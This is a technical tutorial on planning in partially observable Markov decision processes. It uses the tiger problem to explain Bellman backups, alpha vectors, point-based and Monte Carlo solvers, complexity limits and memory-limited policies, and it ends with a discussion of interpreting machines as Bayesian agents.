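The more cautious of the last two agents earns more reward per door, averaging 5.16 after listening penalties, against 3.99 for the two-growl agent. But it listens 4.24 times on average before opening a door, while the two-growl agent listens 2.68 times. Each door therefore takes it 5.24 steps instead of 3.68, and it earns less per step, 0.98 against 1.08.

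### The Bellman equation

Outperforming four other policies doesn't prove that a policy is optimal, because there are infinitely many more. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, provides a general test.

Let $V^*(b)$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve from belief $b$. Whatever the policy, it begins with some action $a$, which earns $\sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$ on average. An observation $o$ follows with probability $P(o \mid b, a)$, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b^{a,o}$. Because nothing else in the history helps to predict the environment, the best continuation is worth $V^*(b^{a,o})$. The best first action is therefore the one that achieves the maximum in

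$$V^*(b) = \max_{a} \left[ \sum_s b(s) R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V^*(b^{a,o}) \right].$$

This equation has only one bounded solution. Suppose there were two, and the largest gap between them were $d$. The right-hand side multiplies each solution by $\gamma$, so the two right-hand sides can differ by at most $\gamma d$. But the right-hand sides equal the solutions, so $d \le \gamma d$, and $d$ must be zero. The same argument gives a method for computing $V^*$, called value iteration, which starts with any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round, or backup, multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

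To test the two-growl policy, we need its value at every belief the agent could reach from an even start, which means at every whole-number lead, including leads the policy avoids. We assume the agent opens the safer door at any lead of two or more. The table gives the value of taking each action once and then following the two-growl policy.

| Lead | Listen | Open the safer door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.37 | −26.60 |
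| 1 | 21.44 | 11.90 |
| 2 | 24.38 | 25.08 |
| 3 | 25.41 | 27.80 |

At a lead of two, for instance, the next growl comes from the same side with probability 0.829 and takes the agent to a lead of three, where opening is worth 27.80. A growl from the other side takes the agent back to a lead of one, where the value is 21.44. Listening is therefore worth $-1 + 0.95\,(0.829 \times 27.80 + 0.171 \times 21.44) \approx 24.38$.

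The table needs no further rows for leads of three or more, because the agent would open the same door after either growl. Listening again couldn't change its decision, and would give a reward of −1 and delay everything else by a step.

The policy thus picks the better action at every lead, so its value satisfies the Bellman equation. Because that equation has a unique solution, no other policy can do better from an even start. The margin is thin at a lead of two, where listening once more would lower the value by only 0.70.

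### Why the value of a fixed plan is linear

The Bellman equation covers a continuum of beliefs, so a computer can't work through them one by one. It can still find an exact solution when the number of remaining steps is fixed, because the value function then has a simple shape.

With $t$ steps left, a deterministic plan is a tree: an action at the root, a branch for each observation, an action at the end of each branch, and so on. Kaelbling and colleagues call this a policy tree. Take the two-step plan "listen, then open the right-hand door if the growl came from the left, and otherwise listen again". If the tiger is on the left, the plan is worth

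$$-1 + 0.95\,(0.85 \times 10 + 0.15 \times (-1)) \approx 6.93,$$

and if the tiger is on the right it is worth −16.06 by a similar sum. An agent that believes "tiger left" with probability $b$ therefore expects $6.93b - 16.06(1 - b)$. On a graph with $b$ along the bottom, this is a straight line. The belief only sets the weights on the two numbers. It can't change the numbers themselves, since the agent follows the tree without consulting its belief.

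The list of a plan's values, one for each hidden state, is its alpha vector $\alpha_p$. The value of plan $p$ at belief $b$ is $\alpha_p \cdot b = \sum_s \alpha_p(s)\, b(s)$. There are finitely many plans (3 with one step left in the tiger problem, 27 with two, 2,187 with three), and the agent can choose whichever is best for its present belief:

$$V_t(b) = \max_p \; \alpha_p \cdot b.$$

The graph of $V_t$ is the upper surface of finitely many straight lines or, with more than two hidden states, of planes. This surface is always convex, meaning here that it sags in the middle. Kaelbling and colleagues give the intuitive reason that an agent whose belief is in the middle is unsure of the state and can't choose its actions well. Convexity also means that evidence obtained without losing reward never lowers the expected value. If a clue could move the belief from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, the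 average of the values at 0.2 and 0.8 is at least the value at 0.5.

### One backup, step by step

In the tiger problem with one step remaining, the three plans are the three actions. Their vectors, with the value for "tiger left" first, are (−1, −1) for listening, (−100, 10) for opening the left door and (10, −100) for opening the right door. Opening the right door is best when $b$ is above 0.9, opening the left door is best when $b$ is below 0.1, and listening is best in between.

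To get the vectors for two steps, we first form every combination of a first action with a one-step plan for each growl. That makes $3 \times 3^2 = 27$ candidates. Next we calculate each candidate's vector from the vectors $\alpha_o$ of the plans it continues with:

$$\alpha(s) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a) \sum_o Z(o \mid s', a)\, \alpha_o(s').$$

Finally, we discard, or prune, every candidate that isn't the best at any belief. Five remain, and the table lists them with two of the discarded plans.

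| Two-step plan | Value if the tiger is left | Value if the tiger is right | Best when $b$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left, then listen | −100.95 | 9.05 | below 0.024 |
| Listen, then open left after a right growl, otherwise listen | −16.06 | 6.93 | 0.024 to 0.386 |
| Listen twice | −1.95 | −1.95 | 0.386 to 0.614 |
| Listen, then open right after a left growl, otherwise listen | 6.93 | −16.06 | 0.614 to 0.976 |
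| Open right, then listen | 9.05 | −100.95 | above 0.976 |
| Listen, then open the door opposite the growl | −7.175 | −7.175 | never |
| Listen, then open right whatever the growl | 8.50 | −96.00 | never |

The plan in the sixth row is worse than listening twice wherever the tiger is. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) notes that a solver can drop such a vector at any stage, since it can never contribute to the surface later either. The last plan is harder to eliminate because no single plan beats it in both columns, but at every belief one of the two plans above 0.614 does better. A solver detects this by using linear programming to search for a belief at which the last plan beats all the others, and finding none.

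Kaelbling and colleagues solve the two-step problem without discounting and get a policy that never opens a door first. Without discounting, the last plan in the table has the same values as "open right, then listen" (9 and −101), so a solver may keep either. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of collecting the reward early.

After pruning, the next backup combines only five vectors, which gives $3 \times 5^2 = 75$ candidates instead of 2,187 plans. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of observations. With ten possible observations instead of two, five vectors would produce over 29 million candidates. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues avoids listing them all. For each action, it starts with one vector and searches for a belief, called a witness, at which its current set of vectors underestimates the true value. It adds the best vector for that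 belief and repeats until no witness is left.

With an endless future, the optimal value function is still convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces. The tiger problem is one of the easier cases. When Kaelbling and colleagues ran value iteration on a discounted version, the pattern of plans settled after 56 steps and then repeated, and they could derive the two-growl controller from that pattern.

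Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, works with the controller directly, using an algorithm he first described in 1998. The algorithm solves the controller's linear equations, does one backup, and compares the new vectors with the old. If a new vector is better than an old one in every hidden state, it replaces the old vector's internal state. Other new vectors become additional internal states. If the backup changes nothing, the controller is optimal. Even if that never happens, the algorithm gets within any chosen error of the optimum after finitely many rounds. On an aircraft-identification problem, it took just over three hours to reach an accuracy that took value iteration more than three days. But both methods depend on the backup, and Hansen found that even the fastest version of the backup was too slow for problems with more than about ten or fifteen states,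 actions or observations.

### How hard exact planning is

These difficulties are partly unavoidable. When the agent can see the state, a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Researchers already knew this when *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees the state only partly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists expect that none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm.

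The result is about the yes-or-no question of whether a given POMDP has a policy whose expected total reward over a given number of steps reaches a given target. The number of steps must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem. A computer can then explore the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, which takes little memory but exponential time. With a horizon of $10^{100}$ steps, which takes only a few characters to write down, it couldn't store even one branch. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* adds that the result assumes nothing about how compactly one can write the policy.

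For endless problems, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy has a value above the threshold. The theorem covers discounted and undiscounted total reward, average reward, and the avoidance of bad states.

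This seems to contradict value iteration, which gets as close as we like to the optimal value of any discounted problem. In the tiger problem no reward is larger than 100 in size, so everything after the first $n$ steps can change a policy's value by at most

$$\sum_{k=n}^{\infty} 0.95^k \times 100 = 2000 \times 0.95^n.$$

For $n = 238$ this is less than 0.01, so a solver that plans 238 steps ahead and ignores later steps comes within 0.01 of the optimal value.

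The two results are compatible because an approximation can show whether the optimal value is above or below a threshold, except when it equals the threshold. For example, computing the optimal value of the tiger problem to within 0.1 is enough to show that some policy is worth more than 19. A smaller difference may need a more precise calculation, but some finite precision is always enough. If the two values are equal, however, refining the estimate will never confirm it, and the theorem implies that no algorithm can recognise all such ties. We could recognise a tie in the tiger problem because a finite controller is optimal and its equations give the exact value, 4,063,900/209,789, but some other POMDPs have no finite optimal controller.

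The approximation also fails without discounting. Longer plans still give better lower bounds on the optimal value, but there is no limit on how much even longer plans might add. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximation only for undiscounted objectives. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls near-optimal solutions undecidable for discounted problems as well. The calculation above shows that this is wrong if "near-optimal" means within a chosen error of the optimal value.

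Recent work looks for undiscounted problems whose values an algorithm can approximate. *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies the highest probability with which an agent can reach a set of target states. In general, no algorithm can approximate this probability even to within one third. The paper proves that an algorithm can approximate it to any accuracy if the current state, the action and the observation together always determine the next state. Once an agent learns the state of such an environment, it never loses track of it. The proven bound on the running time is triply exponential, so the result shows what is possible in principle.

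Fijalkow and colleagues list the tiger problem among their examples, which fits a version that ends when the agent opens a door. In the 1998 version, used here, even an agent that knew where the tiger was would lose track of it by opening a door.

### Point-based methods

An agent never reaches most of the possible beliefs. The two-growl agent reaches only five, so a solver that does its backups at those five points alone can ignore most of the candidate plans. Point-based value iteration uses this idea.

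*Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2025) describes a solver that keeps one alpha vector for each belief in a finite sample. To update the vector at belief $b$, the solver computes the next belief for each action and observation and selects the old vector with the highest value there. It then combines these vectors for each action and keeps the result with the highest value at $b$.

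When $b = 0.85$ and two steps remain, listening and hearing a growl from the left raises the agent's belief to 0.970, where the best one-step plan is to open the right-hand door. A growl from the right lowers the belief to 0.5, where the best one-step plan is to listen again. Listening first and then following these one-step plans gives a two-step plan with vector (6.93, −16.06), worth 3.48 at $b$, while opening the right-hand door at once is worth −7.45. The solver has found the best of the 27 plans for this belief without listing the others.

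In return, it gives up exactness at beliefs outside the sample, where the best plan may be one that the solver never built. The loss is bounded, and the bound shrinks as the sample covers the reachable beliefs more densely. In the tiger problem, repeated backups at the five beliefs converge to the exact value, because the optimal policy never leads from these five to any other.

The choice of points therefore matters a great deal. According to *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025), early methods spread the points evenly over all beliefs, which scales badly, while the leading solvers, HSVI and SARSOP, search for beliefs like those that would arise under an optimal policy. These solvers also keep an upper bound on the optimal value alongside the lower bound from the alpha vectors. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement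 learning* (2026) explains that the optimal value lies between the two, so the gap shows how far the solver could still be from it.

A solver can get an upper limit by computing the value for an agent with more information. An agent that saw the tiger before every step would collect 10 each time, for a value of 200. The fast informed bound, the traditional starting point for SARSOP, corresponds to an agent that learns each hidden state one step late. In the tiger problem, that agent would alternate between listening and opening the safe door, for a value of 87.2. The true optimum is 19.37, so the search has a wide gap to close even from the lower of these limits. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* proposes upper limits that start closer to the optimum and are still practical to compute.

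Engineers also use the basic method without such limits. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) applies point-based value iteration to digital twins, which are computer models kept in step with a physical system. The solver stops when the chosen action at every sampled belief has stayed the same for a fixed number of rounds, or when it runs out of time. At run time, the agent takes the action attached to the alpha vector with the highest value at the current belief. Stable actions are a practical sign that the solver has finished, but they don't by themselves limit the error.

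### Sampling methods

The methods so far work offline, computing a policy for every situation before the agent starts. An online planner looks ahead only from the current situation, takes one action, and plans again after the next observation. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) reports that the best solvers are now usually online, because they handle larger problems.

The best-known online planner is POMCP, which Silver and Veness published in 2010. It needs no table of probabilities, only a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward. It approximates the belief by a collection of sampled hidden states, called particles, and builds a tree whose nodes are histories. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes its stages. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle. At a history $h$ already in the tree, the planner simulates the action with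 the highest score

$$\hat V(ha) + c \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average return so far from taking $a$ after $h$, $N(h)$ and $N(ha)$ are the numbers of earlier visits to $h$ and $ha$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that the planner has seldom tried. When a simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds a new node and continues the simulation with a simple default policy, then uses the total reward to update the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the highest average, and the resulting history becomes the root of the next tree.

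A planner that relies on sampling cannot be certain which action is best. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes that the error falls only with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving it takes four times as many. At a lead of two in the tiger problem, opening the door is better than listening by 0.70. But a single opening earns either 10 or −100, with a standard deviation of about 19. After 100 simulated openings the average reward is typically off by 1.9, so the planner may well choose wrongly. After 10,000 it is typically off by 0.19. The estimates vary more in problems with many hidden variables. Rao-Blackwellised methods reduce this variation by calculating part of the average exactly and sampling only the rest.

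Rare rewards cause a different problem. *POrTAL* (2025) explains that POMCP begins by trying all possible paths, so when the goal is distant and there are many actions, few simulations reach a reward. Until one does, the averages give the planner no reason to prefer any direction.

If observations are continuous, such as distances from a laser, two simulations almost never produce the same observation. Each simulation would start a new branch, and no node below the first level would collect enough visits for a useful average. Planners such as POMCPOW use progressive widening, which adds new branches to a node only slowly as its visits increase and otherwise sends simulations down existing ones. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) studies how well this kind of tree search performs after a limited number of simulations, as when a robot must act by a deadline.

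*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) keeps the sampling but changes the goal. It replaces the ordinary average with the average over the worst outcomes, and a parameter sets what fraction to count. If we count the worst tenth, opening a door at a lead of two is worth −23 instead of 6.7, because almost a third of that tenth consists of maulings. At a lead of three it is worth about 4, so an agent with this goal has a reason to wait for the third growl.

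*Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* removes duplication found in all these trees by merging nodes whose beliefs are similar. In the tiger problem, a tree of histories with up to ten growls has 2,047 nodes if the agent only listens, but those histories lead to only 21 different beliefs. After merging, simulations of different histories add to the same averages. Nodes can merge even at different depths, so branches can loop back and the tree becomes a finite controller.

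## Choosing a policy when memory is limited

The two-growl controller is optimal with five internal states, but few problems have an optimal controller that small. A robot's processor may be too slow to update a belief over many hidden states, and an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the probabilities the update requires. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give both reasons for studying agents that use a simpler internal state, such as a window of recent observations and actions.

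Suppose a window agent in the tiger problem remembers only its last two steps and opens a door after hearing two growls in a row from the same side. Like the two-growl controller, it needs five internal states: a fresh start, one unmatched growl from the left or right, and a matching pair from the left or right. The two differ only when a left growl is followed by a right one, or the reverse. After a left growl and then a right one, the two-growl controller returns to its start, because the growls cancel. The window agent keeps the right growl as the possible beginning of a pair, and if another right growl comes, it opens the left-hand door with a belief of only 0.85 that the tiger is on the right. Its value from an even belief is 12.04, compared with 19.37 for the two-growl controller. Since both have five states, the difference is due entirely to what they remember.

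### Why the usual Bellman equation fails

Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by choosing its actions from its internal state $m$. For every history $h_t$ and action $a_t$,

$$E[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \hat r(m_t, a_t), \qquad P(m_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \hat P(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t).$$

Sinha and Mahajan call an internal state an information state if it predicts both the reward and the next internal state as well as the whole history does. The belief is one example. A Bellman equation written over information states gives an optimal policy.

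The window agent violates the second condition, the Markov property for internal states. Suppose it has one unmatched growl from the right. Its internal state is the same whether that was the first growl since a fresh start or came after a single growl from the left, but the probability that the next growl comes from the right is 0.745 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Unlike a belief given the whole history, the probability of a hidden state given only the internal state $m$ depends on the agent's policy, because the policy determines which histories lead to $m$. Changing the action at one internal state may therefore change the probabilities of hidden states given the other internal states. The Bellman equation doesn't account for this because it improves each action separately.

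### Two states that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much a memoryless agent can lose. Their environment has two actions and two hidden states that produce the same observation. Each action is right in one state and wrong in the other. The right action earns $+R$ and moves the environment to the other state, while the wrong action earns $-R$ and leaves the state unchanged.

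Let $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the agent knows where it starts. If it always takes the same action, at best it is right once and then wrong forever, for a value of $1 - 0.9/(1 - 0.9) = -8$. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step, its expected reward is always zero. With one bit of memory, it can alternate between the actions and earn 1 at every step, for a value of 10. If it alternates but begins with the wrong action, it is wrong only on the first step, and its value is 8. All these values are proportional to $R$, so increasing $R$ can make the loss from confusing two states as large as we like.

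Singh and colleagues give zero as the most that a memoryless agent can achieve here. That is exact if the two starting states are equally likely. With a known start, an agent that takes the action that is right at the start with probability $p$ has the value

$$\frac{(2p - 1)(1 - 2\gamma p)}{1 - \gamma},$$

which peaks at about 0.03 when $p \approx 0.528$. A slight bias makes the first step a better bet and costs little later. Singh and colleagues object to giving the start this much influence in a problem that never ends, and they recommend maximising the average reward per step instead. By that measure the fair coin is best.

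Ordinary learning methods can fail badly in this environment. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, using a Bellman equation that treats the observation as if it were the state. Suppose the agent has two actions, A and B, and explores by choosing A 70% of the time. Choosing A leads to the state where B is right, so the agent spends 70% of its time there. On average A then earns −0.4 and B earns 0.4. Q-learning therefore favours always choosing B and estimates the value of doing so as $0.4/(1 - 0.9) = 4$. The value is actually −8 or −10, depending on the starting state. If the agent had explored mostly with B, Q-learning would have favoured A.

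### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes the same difficulty in decision theory. In its example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he misses both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

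He can't plan to take the second exit, because he won't know when he is there. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each junction, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1 - p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$.

Now he reaches a junction. His preferences haven't changed, and he knew he would get here, so he seems to have no reason to change his plan. But he can also ask where he is. Over many trips with $p = 2/3$, he meets the first junction three times for every two times he meets the second, so he gives the first a probability of 0.6. If he now picks a new $p$ for this junction and any later one, he expects

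$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to the plan gives 1.6, so he appears to gain by exiting more often. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both junctions would average only 1 per trip, and 0.6 would no longer be the correct probability that he is at the first junction. The only plan that is optimal under the belief it produces is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19, still less than $4/3$.

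Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is a paradox. They argue that at a junction he controls only what he does there. He will reason in the same way at the other junction, but he can't change that decision from here. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* writes out the calculation. Let $q$ be the probability that he continues at the other junction and $p$ the probability that he continues at this one. His expected payoff is

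$$\frac{1}{1+q}\,\big[4p(1-q) + pq\big] + \frac{q}{1+q}\,\big[4(1-p) + p\big].$$

Increasing $p$ changes his expected payoff by $(4 - 6q)/(1 + q)$ times the increase. He should therefore continue for certain if $q$ is below 2/3 and exit for certain if it is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 he can't gain by changing his action, so the plan made in the bar is the only stable one.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that every optimal plan passes this test, but they dispute that it is the only reasonable test. In a reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes his mind now should not treat that as evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles later. They also object to Gilboa's approach. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* proposes replacing the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. That game has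 an extra equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no single absent-minded driver could achieve.

The dispute makes no difference to someone programming a driverless car with the same poor memory. The calculation that gives 1/3 assumes that the driver followed the old plan until this junction and will follow the new one from here on. A fixed program that runs at both junctions can't switch plans, so its best setting is 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein consider it obvious that the driver should commit to the plan that is best in advance. They leave open how he should reason if he really can reconsider on the road.

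### Clocks and coins

Sinha and Mahajan classify policies on a given internal state by whether they use a clock and whether they use chance. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, while a non-stationary one may change its rule as time passes. Either kind may be deterministic or random. If the internal state is an information state, the best policies in all these classes are equally good. Otherwise they can differ greatly:

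| Best policy of each kind | Two look-alike states, known start | Absent-minded driver |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary and deterministic | −8 | 1 |
| Stationary and random | 0.03 | 4/3 |
| Non-stationary, deterministic or random | 10 | 4 |
| Any policy on the whole history | 10 | 4 |

A clock fully solves the problem for both agents because they can work out from it which state they are in. In the tiger problem, a clock helps the window agent only partly. Suppose that agent counts its steps in threes. It listens on the first two steps, and on the third it opens a door if the last two growls agree and otherwise listens again. It now never uses the same growl in two different pairs, and its value rises from 12.04 to 16.20. Its value is still below 19.37 because it wastes a step whenever the growls disagree.

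A clock can itself need a lot of memory. In an example from Sinha and Mahajan, an agent walks along an endless row of cells. One action is right in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing each time, and the other is right everywhere else. A right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while a wrong one gives −1 and sends it back to the first cell. An agent that knows the time can always be right. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted reward is 10, compared with about 4.0 for the best deterministic rule based on the current observation. But because the gaps keep growing, a clock that repeats after a fixed number of steps could not produce the right sequence on its own.

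To find the best non-stationary policy, Sinha and Mahajan describe the designer's approach. The designer sees nothing once the agent has started, but can calculate the joint probability $\xi(s, m)$ of each hidden state and internal state. At every step the designer picks a complete rule $d$ that assigns an action to each internal state. The rule and the current $\xi$ determine the expected reward $r(\xi, d)$ and the next joint distribution $F(\xi, d)$, so $\xi$ has the Markov property that $m$ lacks. The Bellman equation is valid again:

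$$V(\xi) = \max_d \big[\, r(\xi, d) + \gamma V(F(\xi, d)) \,\big].$$

If the two look-alike states are equally likely at the start and the designer's rule is to take action A first, the expected reward on the first step is zero. If A was right, the environment moves to the state where B is right; if A was wrong, the environment was already in that state and stays there. The designer therefore knows the state after one step without having seen anything, and can alternate actions from then on. The value is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

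The same equation shows why an agent with a clock gains nothing from randomness. The value $V$ is convex in $\xi$, so a mixture of rules is never worth more than the best rule in it. Sinha and Mahajan believe this result is new. However, the method takes a lot of computation. With three actions and five internal states, there are $3^5 = 243$ deterministic rules to compare at each step, for every $\xi$ that might arise, and the agent then has to store or compute a schedule of rules that may never repeat.

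### Searching for a stationary policy

Without a clock, a designer can adjust the probabilities of a random policy little by little. The designer can evaluate any such policy by solving linear equations, as for a controller. If the policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, its value $J$ changes at the rate

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{s, m, a} d(s, m, a)\, Q(s, m, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid m).$$

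Here $d$ is the expected discounted number of times the combination occurs, and $Q$ is the value of taking the action once and then returning to the policy.

For the absent-minded driver there is only one parameter, his probability $q$ of continuing, and no discounting. On each trip he visits the first junction once, where continuing is worth $4 - 3q$ more than exiting. He visits the second junction $q$ times on average, where continuing is worth 3 less. The slope is therefore

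$$(4 - 3q) - 3q = 4 - 6q,$$

which is zero at 2/3. This is the numerator in the calculation for Aumann and colleagues' argument. Policy search does as they recommend: it considers a different action at one visit while holding the behaviour at all other visits fixed, and then adds up the results.

A zero slope guarantees at most that small changes to the policy won't help. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a person makes a move, forgets it, and moves again. Playing right both times is best, but a person who plays left both times can't gain by changing either move alone. A search that starts near "left, left" may therefore stop there.

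No fast method is likely to avoid such traps in every problem. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The same paper reports, however, that in practice Loch and Singh often got very good memoryless policies from sarsa(λ), a learning method that relies less than Q-learning on treating the observation as a state.

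The slope formula also requires the hidden state, which a learning agent doesn't see. If the agent trains in a simulator, the part of the program that estimates $Q$ can read the hidden state, even though the policy can't. Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic method.

### Approximate information states

Another approach accepts that $m$ isn't a perfect summary and measures how far off it is. The designer chooses some reward function $\hat r(m, a)$ and some transition probabilities $\hat P(m' \mid m, a)$, and solves the ordinary Bellman equation as though they were exact. Let $\varepsilon$ be a bound on the error in the expected reward, and $\delta$ a bound on the error in the probabilities of the next internal state, whatever the history. The policy then falls short of the best policy on the whole history by at most

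$$\frac{2}{1 - \gamma}\,\big[\,\varepsilon + \gamma\, \delta\, \rho(\hat V)\,\big].$$

The factor $\rho(\hat V)$ depends on how the designer measures the distance between probability distributions. If $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences, $\rho(\hat V)$ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values in the approximate solution. Sinha and Mahajan also let the errors vary over time, in which case $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are discounted averages.

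The bound is generous. Suppose an internal state for the tiger problem predicts rewards to within 0.1 and the next internal state to within $\delta = 0.01$. If its values span the same range as the two-growl agent's, from 19.37 to 25.08, the policy could lose up to

$$40 \times (0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \times 2.86) \approx 5.1,$$

which is over a quarter of the optimal value. The bound also covers histories that the agent would never produce, such as those with a lead of three or more. The two-growl controller has no separate states for these, so its $\varepsilon$ is positive, although its policy loses nothing.

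The two errors are more useful as targets for training. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, and training determines how it updates them. Adding $\lambda \varepsilon^2 + (1 - \lambda)\delta^2$ to the quantity that training minimises, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, pushes the network to keep information that helps it predict rewards and its own next state. Sinha and Mahajan report that adding these terms significantly improved both Q-learning and an actor-critic method in the larger and more complicated environments of Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks, but made no measurable difference to asymmetric actor-critic methods. They also cite an argument that Q-learning doesn't need the reward term, because the values it learns already contain the rewards.

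### How to tell that memory is too small

A designer can check the two conditions for an information state directly. Among occasions with the same internal state and action, the earlier history should not help predict the next observation or the reward. The window agent fails this check because, in its record, a growl follows an unmatched growl at two different rates, depending on the earlier history.

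If an agent can improve on the best stationary deterministic policy by using a clock or randomising its actions, its internal state has lost relevant information. Neither would help if the internal state were an information state.

Learning can also reveal the problem. In an ordinary Markov problem, Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. If the final values change with the exploration policy, as they did for the two look-alike states, the internal state leaves out information that affects what happens next.

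One can also compare two ways of estimating the same policy's value. Temporal-difference learning, in its simplest form TD(0), estimates the value of an observation from the next reward and the estimated value of the next observation. Monte Carlo estimation averages the complete returns that followed the observation. Singh and colleagues use an example from Richard Sutton in which two observations both lead, without reward, to the same third observation. A reward of 2 reliably follows the third observation if the agent came from one of the first two, but not if it came from the other. TD(0) gives the first two observations the same value because the same observation follows both, while Monte Carlo estimation gives them different values because it uses complete returns.

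These signs show that the agent is missing information, but that information might not improve its policy. Cassandra and colleagues' controller for the four-by-four grid is optimal even though the belief is different each time it returns to the same internal state. The designer has to add memory and measure the gain to find out how much the missing information would help. For the window agent, one extra bit is enough to raise the value to 19.37. The bit records whether the agent has heard an odd or even number of growls since its last fresh start, and the agent opens a door only when the number is even. It therefore takes the growls in separate pairs and acts on the first pair that agrees. The lead is then exactly two, because all the earlier pairs have cancelled out.

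## Attributing beliefs and goals to a given machine

The earlier sections covered how to find a good policy for a given problem. The reverse task is to start from a machine, work out its table of internal states, and determine whether those states count as beliefs and whether its actions amount to pursuing a goal.

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether a machine has beliefs and goals depends on which description predicts it best. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the machine from its parts and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat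 is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, since the alternative is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

Biehl and Virgo propose a different test. They assume we know exactly how the machine works and check whether we can assign it beliefs and a goal without contradiction, rather than comparing predictions.

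### Two conditions for solving a POMDP

The test uses an interpretation map, a function $\psi$ that assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced such maps for machines that receive observations but don't act. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) later connected these maps with the principle from control theory that a successful controller must contain a model of what it has to counteract.

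Biehl and Virgo add actions and rewards. They take a Moore machine with action rule $\pi$ and update rule $U$, and a POMDP with the same actions and observations. The POMDP's hidden states and rewards belong only to the interpretation. They need not exist in the physical world, and the machine never observes the rewards.

The belief condition requires the assigned beliefs to follow Bayes' rule. If the machine is in state $m$ and observes $o$, its next state $U(m, o)$ must have the belief

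$$\psi(s' \mid U(m,o)) = \frac{\sum_s \kappa(s', o \mid s, \pi(m))\, \psi(s \mid m)}{\sum_{s, s''} \kappa(s'', o \mid s, \pi(m))\, \psi(s \mid m)},$$

where $\kappa$ gives the probability of the next hidden state and observation together. If the machine moves at random, every state it might move to must have this belief. When the denominator is zero, the POMDP rules out the observation, and the condition allows the machine to do anything.

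The action condition requires each action to be optimal for the belief assigned to the current state:

$$\pi(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy of the POMDP, and it gives one action for every belief. If the definition let a machine choose freely among equally good actions, a POMDP whose rewards are all zero would fit every machine.

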